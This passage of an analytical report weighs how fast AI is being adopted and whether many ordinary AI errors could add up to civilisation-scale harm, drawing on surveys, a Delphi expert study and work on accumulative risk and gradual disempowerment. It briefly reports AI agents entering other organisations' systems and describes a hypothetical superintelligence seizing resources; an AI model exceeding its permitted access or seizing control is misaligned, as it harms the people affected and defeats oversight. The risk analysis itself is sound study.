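Many disagreements about the speed of adoption come from using "adoption" to mean different things. Most surveys count both a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy an e-mail and an insurer that lets an AI agent settle claims as users. To judge the risk of accidents, it helps to know how many people and organisations use AI, how much of their work they do with it, what decisions they let it make, and whether they could still work without it.

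AI adoption has grown fastest in breadth. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 88 per cent of surveyed organisations use AI and that generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor question such comparisons because personal computers were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free.

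The figure is much lower when a survey represents all American firms, most of which are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used Census Bureau data and found that 18 per cent of firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms expected the share to reach 22 per cent within six months. It took about eight, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 per cent already used AI. A fault in a popular system could therefore reach many of the largest firms while most small ones still didn't use AI.

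The logistic curve allows a rough comparison of how fast different kinds of use are growing. The figure for lawyers comes from a 2024 survey cited by the AI Futures Project.

| Kind of use | Growth | Implied time from 5% to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors using AI to help with diagnosis | 12% to 17% in about two years | about 14 years |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 18% to 22% in eight months | about 8 years |
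| Legal professionals using AI at all | 19% to 79% in one year | about 1 year |

Each row uses only two surveys, so a change in the questions or respondents could alter it greatly. The lawyers' figure is especially doubtful, because few habits spread that quickly through a cautious profession. Still, the table suggests how both sides could find support for their views, since experimenting with AI can spread within a year or two, while using it for a particular risky task takes much longer to become common.

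Figures for hours of use are older and less certain. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but the Knight essay reports that this came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The share of working hours has probably risen since. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies* reports that 62 per cent of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI at work or at home. Nearly 90 per cent of these users used it every week, but only a quarter, or about 16 per cent of everyone surveyed, used it every day.

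It is harder to find out how much authority people give AI. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but a frequent user may only be summarising documents. In Bonney and colleagues' data, 66 per cent of the firms that had adopted AI used it to help people with their tasks. Stanford HAI found that the use of AI agents was still at an early stage in 2025, though most of the organisations surveyed used AI in some form.

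There is least evidence about fallback. Only 2 per cent of the AI-using firms in the Census data reported that AI had reduced employment, so firms don't seem to have begun mass dismissals of the people who could take over from AI. But Bonney and colleagues also found that employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into their business functions and invested in it. A firm can also lose its fallback without dismissing anyone, for example if it stops training beginners. In the AMA survey, 70 per cent of doctors were very or somewhat concerned that today's students and residents would lose skills because of AI.

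### What pushes adoption ahead of reliability

A company that checks every AI decision may lose customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and warn that people required to approve everything often approve without looking. They note that mining, meatpacking and steamboats went through periods when firms competed by neglecting safety. Firms could do this because the losses from accidents fell on workers and customers, and regulation helped by shifting those losses to the firms.

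Self-driving cars have been a more encouraging case. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, whereas Cruise moved faster, had its licence revoked and fell behind. But people can easily tell when a car has crashed and which company made it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm the recommendation systems do and companies have had less reason to change them. Missed diagnoses and wrongly refused benefits are often more like the harms of social media, because the person affected may never learn that software was involved.

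Managers can also push adoption ahead of reliability by measuring how many people use a tool instead of how well it works. Amazon set a target for the share of its developers who used its coding agent every week. Such a target gives people a reason to use a tool even for tasks it does badly, and may discourage them from reporting its failures.

Free tools can spread with less scrutiny than expensive ones. When a hospital spends millions on software, somebody usually has to justify the purchase, which gives others a chance to ask how well it works. Stanford HAI notes that most generative AI tools are free or nearly free to consumers, so people can start using them without justifying the expense to anyone.

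### What slows adoption down

Liability makes institutions cautious if they expect to pay for an AI system's mistakes, and it works best when victims can trace the harm to its source. Uncertainty about who is liable may slow adoption even more than strict rules would. In the AMA survey, doctors ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory changes that would increase their trust in and use of AI. Such rules would probably be good for patients, but they could speed up adoption.

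Licensing can stop a dangerous product altogether, as it did with Cruise's cars. It is less effective against general-purpose tools. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, but a doctor can privately ask a chatbot about a patient without going through any process that the regulator or the hospital controls.

Insurers could demand tests before they cover a company's use of AI, or charge more if the company has no fallback. They have a strong reason to worry about shared models. An insurer with a thousand hospital clients can easily pay for losses at ten of them each year, but if they all use the same system, it may have to pay for losses at all thousand at once. Insurers might respond by excluding AI failures from their policies. Some companies would then hesitate to buy AI systems, while others would use them without insurance. Most of the estimated losses from the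 CrowdStrike outage were uninsured.

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as one of the brakes on adoption. Since their essay, the EU has postponed those requirements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay matters more if adoption is fast. Suppose that 22 per cent of institutions used a particular high-risk system in July 2026. If adoption takes eight years to go from 5 to 50 per cent, about 32 per cent will use the system by December 2027. If it takes one year, over 90 per cent will already be using it when the requirements begin to apply.

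### The cost of waiting

Delaying a good system also causes harm. The Swedish breast-screening trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it. A programme that screens a million women a year would miss about 1,400 cancers by waiting a year, although some would never have caused trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology at enormous cost. Much of the benefit from AI is less dramatic. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were gaining $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

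Slower adoption reduces both the harm and the benefit. Suppose that an AI tool prevents ten serious injuries a year in each hospital that uses it, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault that causes 100. The expected harm is five injuries, so a hospital that waits a year avoids five on average but fails to prevent ten. A hospital that expected more harm than benefit shouldn't adopt the tool at any speed.

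This calculation can be wrong because harm may grow faster than the number of users, as it does when failures at some hospitals overwhelm the rest, and because some harm can't be reversed. Waiting also helps if people learn something in the meantime. It is therefore often best to let a few institutions use the system first and watch their results closely, then expand quickly if it works. Finding faults in one year instead of two limits the share of institutions exposed as much as halving the speed of adoption would, without the years of lost benefit. But monitoring only helps if somebody is prepared to stop the system when a problem is found.

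### When one user is enough

The logistic model doesn't apply when a single user can do enormous harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their case for slow diffusion doesn't cover attackers.

They also exclude military AI from their account of slow diffusion, because much of it is secret and armies compete in different ways from companies. Their account therefore leaves out the area where one accident could most easily kill a million people. The AI Futures Project's forecasts give the armed forces and government officials a central role. It notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, though a contract doesn't show which decisions the department will let the companies' models influence.

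The project's claim about bold users is much stronger for decisions about war than for medicine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine governments use AI in their warning systems and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of a disastrous error. The chance that at least one makes such an error is about 0.9 per cent a year. If one government is reckless and its chance is 10 per cent, the total rises to nearly 11 per cent, even though the other eight are as careful as before. Average adoption is therefore a poor guide to the risk when every country can suffer from one government's mistake.

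The harm can also depend more on a single supplier than on the average user. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if one AI agent controlled nearly every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They see this as a reason to prevent such concentration, since the company's eventual bankruptcy would not make up for the damage.

One government's decision to use the tariff formula affected almost every country at once, regardless of who devised it. A president could also correct that decision quickly by signing another order. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* lists an order that modified the rates on 9 April 2025, a week after the announcement, and another in February 2026 that ended certain tariff actions. If a false intelligence report leads one navy to fire on another's ship, the mistake is much harder to correct, even if only one analyst in that navy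 uses a chatbot.

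## Whether many smaller harms could add up

Robodebt, Epic's first sepsis tool and the CrowdStrike outage all fell far short of civilisation-scale harm, and the institutions involved kept operating. A society that can survive one such failure might still struggle with hundreds of them, especially if each one left it less able to deal with the next.

### Severe, civilisation-scale and unrecoverable harm

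Writers on AI use "catastrophe" for outcomes of very different sizes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. One of their examples is the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

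Robodebt did severe harm, but it would have had to be vastly deadlier to reach civilisation scale. A disaster that killed five million people would reach it, yet the survivors could probably rebuild, as people did after 1918. Unrecoverable harm needn't involve any deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists among its unrecoverable outcomes a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people remained alive and even prosperous.

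They also warn that evidence for one step towards such an outcome doesn't support the other steps. Someone who shows that AI errors could disrupt a country's hospitals still has to show that the disruption would spread and that nobody could stop it. Anyone who calls the result unrecoverable also has to explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas has little effect by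 itself.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals hack people's internet-connected fridges and mirrors. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to work together to restore order. AI systems in health care and communications, which used to make minor errors, make worse ones in the chaos. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

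Much of Kasirzadeh's story depends on AI that works well, or on people who use it to do harm. The table separates the parts that could support the claim about error-prone systems from those that couldn't. The right-hand column is this report's judgement, not Kasirzadeh's.

| Part of the scenario | What it requires of AI | Does it support the claim about error-prone AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation eliminates nearly 40% of jobs, and AI maintains itself | Reliable work across much of the economy | No |
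| Laboratories with little expertise develop deadlier pathogens | Expert help with biology | No |
| An attack blacks out three continents | Very capable hacking | No, this is misuse |
| Fake media and personal propaganda destroy trust | Convincing output, true or not | Partly, but most of it is deliberate |
| Governments watch and profile everyone | Cheap analysis of data, accurate or not | Partly, because false matches harm innocent people |
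| AI faults in health care and communications worsen the crisis | Unreliable AI in important work | Yes |

An accident, such as a faulty software update, could replace the cyberattack, because the accumulative route needs only a modest trigger. But the scenario would then depend more heavily on the years of weakening beforehand. Much of that weakening comes from mass unemployment, which requires AI that can actually do the jobs.

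Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that covid-19 quickly turned one region's health crisis into a global emergency. Covid killed millions of people and shows how harm spreads, but it's a poor example of permanent collapse because trade and travel resumed. Interconnection can also help recovery, because unaffected countries can send supplies and experts to affected ones.

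She allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not necessarily permanent. An argument about civilisation-scale harm requires only this version, which is easier to defend.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is a strength, because it directs attention to thresholds and early warning signs that regulators could monitor, much as financial regulators monitor risks to the whole banking system. She accepts that researchers have yet to identify those signs or test the idea in simulations. Until they do, the hypothesis will be hard to refute. If society recovers from 50 AI failures, people could interpret this as evidence that society is resilient or that it is now closer to the threshold.

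### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, ordinary people have some power because economies, states and cultures need their labour, thought and consent. Workers can withdraw their labour, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. If AI replaces people in each of these roles, those checks may weaken without any machine rebelling or anyone deciding to give up control.

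A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its people healthy, educated and willing to work. If it got most of its revenue from a few AI companies instead, it would lose much less by neglecting the public. People might still vote, but they would have lost the bargaining power that helped to make governments listen.

The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes AI that can replace most human work. An employer whose AI agents often fail at a day's work still needs staff, and the staff can still go on strike. AI's unreliability therefore gives people some protection, just as it hinders beginners who want to make biological weapons.

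A smaller version of the argument works with unreliable AI, because bargaining power depends partly on what employers believe. If a manager wrongly thinks software can replace her department, its staff lose influence immediately. They regain it when the software fails, unless they have already left for other careers. By itself, this temporary loss of power for some workers is far less severe than humanity's permanent disempowerment.

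### Sums, chain reactions and damage to correction

Separate harms can add up. Suppose that AI errors kill 5,000 extra people a year in each of 20 countries, for unrelated reasons. After ten years a million people have died, although no country has had a disaster that anyone would compare to a war. In a country where 500,000 people die every year, 5,000 extra deaths are an increase of 1 per cent, which a bad flu season could easily hide. This is the most straightforward way for ordinary errors to reach civilisation scale, but it requires many deadly faults that go uncorrected for a decade.

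The number of faults doing harm at any moment depends on how long each one lasts. If 20 serious faults appear each year and people take three years to correct each one, about as long as it took to stop Robodebt after the first public complaints, 60 are active at a time. If correction takes six months, ten are active. When people correct faults as fast as new ones appear, the number stays constant and the harm doesn't accelerate.

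Failures can also trigger one another. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to a total of two. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.95 it is 20. Above one, the chain can keep growing until nothing is left to fail. Systems could therefore become more dependent on one another for years with little added harm, until another small increase adds a great deal. Kasirzadeh cites work on electrical grids, where the failure of one power station can overload others. She suggests that AI systems could pass on errors in a similar way, if one system's wrong output becomes another's input.

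The known chain reactions involving automated systems have ended quickly. The Flash Crash spread from futures to shares but was over within the hour. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines at the same time, but none of them brought down the others. These cases suggest that each failure usually causes fewer than one further failure of similar size, though they don't rule out a longer chain.

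Damage to the means of correction is harder to see, because at first it may not hurt anyone. A society corrects its mistakes with experts who recognise them, records that show what happened, courts that can order a stop, and sources of information that people trust. Suppose that together these can deal with 25 serious faults a year, and 20 appear. If AI becomes less reliable and 30 appear, a backlog grows by five a year. It grows just as fast if AI gets no worse but the capacity for correction falls to 15.

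Several of the problems already described could reduce that capacity. Doctors may lose skills, engineers may approve code that none of them understands, and tribunals may adopt the same models as the departments they supervise. If an AI system summarises an interview wrongly and the office keeps only the summary, a judge cannot check it against the original. Kasirzadeh adds that fake documents and messages could become so convincing that people no longer know which sources to believe, even when a source is exposing a real fault.

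This kind of damage makes the other two more dangerous, because faults last longer and chain reactions spread more easily. It's the part of the accumulative argument that depends least on powerful AI, since an office can dismiss its experts because its managers overrate a mediocre system. But the evidence so far comes from particular workplaces, and some of it is weak. Nobody has shown that AI has made a whole country worse at correcting its mistakes.

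### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts came from 37 countries. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks received between 34 and 163 ratings.

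For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause within five years. There were two scenarios: "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations would take cost-effective measures. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
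| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than a million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

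Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, only five remained above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

Two of the 24 risks, "overreliance and unsafe use" and "lack of capability or robustness", correspond closely to the argument about error-prone AI. Neither was among the five that stayed above 10 per cent, so with pragmatic mitigations the average estimate for each was between 5 and 10 per cent. The estimates for both were presumably somewhat higher under business as usual, since mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk. The experts ranked overreliance 20th by severity, but it came eighth when each chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about aspects of overreliance that the severity scale didn't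 fully capture.

AI errors also contribute to risks that ranked much higher than overreliance. "False or misleading information", which covers falsehoods that AI spreads by accident, had a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. "Competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race one another and may release error-prone systems, had a 16.6 per cent chance. Overreliance's low rank is therefore not enough to reject the whole argument.

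An outcome can be "catastrophic" in the study without mass death. If a loss of $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death counts for only $100,000. At the boundary between substantial and severe harm, about 100 casualties correspond to $100 million, or $1 million each. Robodebt's unlawful debts would count as severe, as would a disaster that killed 900,000 people.

One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in an otherwise flourishing society. Another took the threshold to be $20 billion a year and thought AI-assisted scams already exceeded it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind was easiest to quantify. After a trial run, they raised the financial threshold from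 $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left losses between those two figures without a level.

The threshold for intangible harm was also broad. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, gives the collapse of democratic norms or privacy as examples. Some such outcomes would be civilisation-scale harm because they would do lasting damage to institutions. But a 10 per cent estimate combines them with expensive scams and lost wages, and nobody can tell from the average how much of the estimate represents a million deaths.

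The percentages are averages of what the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues believed. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they happen. The confidence intervals, such as 8.9 to 18.1 per cent for false information, indicate how much the average might vary with a different selection of similar experts, but not whether such experts tend to exaggerate.

The panel's estimates may be too high. Its members were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but at least one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths,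 so the figures aren't comparable.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their estimates as if the risks were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the combined probability. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. The experts also judged each risk separately, so the study doesn't show whether several moderate harms would interact to produce a much larger one.

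### Whether people would turn against bad systems

The strongest reason to doubt the accumulative argument is that people notice when things get worse. titotal accepts that this applies to Slopworld. Newspapers, opposition parties and rival companies would have ten years of collapsing buildings and wrong diagnoses to point to.

People do sometimes abandon bad systems. One hospital dropped its colonoscopy AI after a trial, Cruise lost its licence for self-driving cars, and Robodebt eventually ended. In each case, somebody could see that the system was failing, had the power to stop it, and could go back to an older way of doing the work.

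People may not notice the failure if the system is right most of the time. One expert in the Delphi study argued that because generative AI is nearly accurate, its users gradually lose their suspicion and then trust it with everything. Slow, scattered harm is also hard to campaign against. The 5,000 extra deaths a year in the earlier example, for instance, would have many different immediate causes.

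The people harmed may also lack the power to reduce the risks. The panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave the public only minimal to moderate responsibility for addressing them. One expert said that those affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The panel gave most of the responsibility to developers and governments, which may have reasons not to act. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to others.

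Robodebt fits this pattern. Its victims were poor, ministers gained from the scheme, and complaints alone didn't stop it. It might have ended sooner if the same error had sent false bills to 433,000 company directors. A backlash is therefore most likely to stop failures that hurt influential people, and harm could most plausibly build up among people whom governments and companies can easily ignore.

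Events in 2026 give the objection only limited support. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents entered other organisations' systems, which shows that a company can stop when the danger is obvious and its reputation is at stake. Amazon responded more mildly to the outage involving its coding agent. It required a second engineer to review access to live systems, but its engineers were still using AI tools in March, when one followed a tool's bad advice. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in about eight months, so more firms adopted it than gave it up.

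These facts are also consistent with AI being useful and most of its faults being tolerable. A firm that adds a safeguard and keeps the tool may be making the right choice, and a low number of reversals doesn't prove that people are failing to correct serious errors. It would be more worrying if firms or governments kept a system after discovering that it did more harm than good. Some hospitals were slow to replace Epic's original sepsis tool, which may be an example.

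If the alternative to an AI system no longer exists, people can't go back to it, however angry or powerful they are. One expert in the Delphi study feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that people could not "just turn it off" and diagnose the problem. The expert's fear was about more capable systems than today's, but the same difficulty can arise with mediocre ones, as it does in titotal's story after the architects have gone.

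Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself mean a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. How long these last will vary. A government can repeal a law on automated decisions within months. If a health service has stopped training radiologists, replacing them will take years and require some experienced radiologists to teach the new ones.
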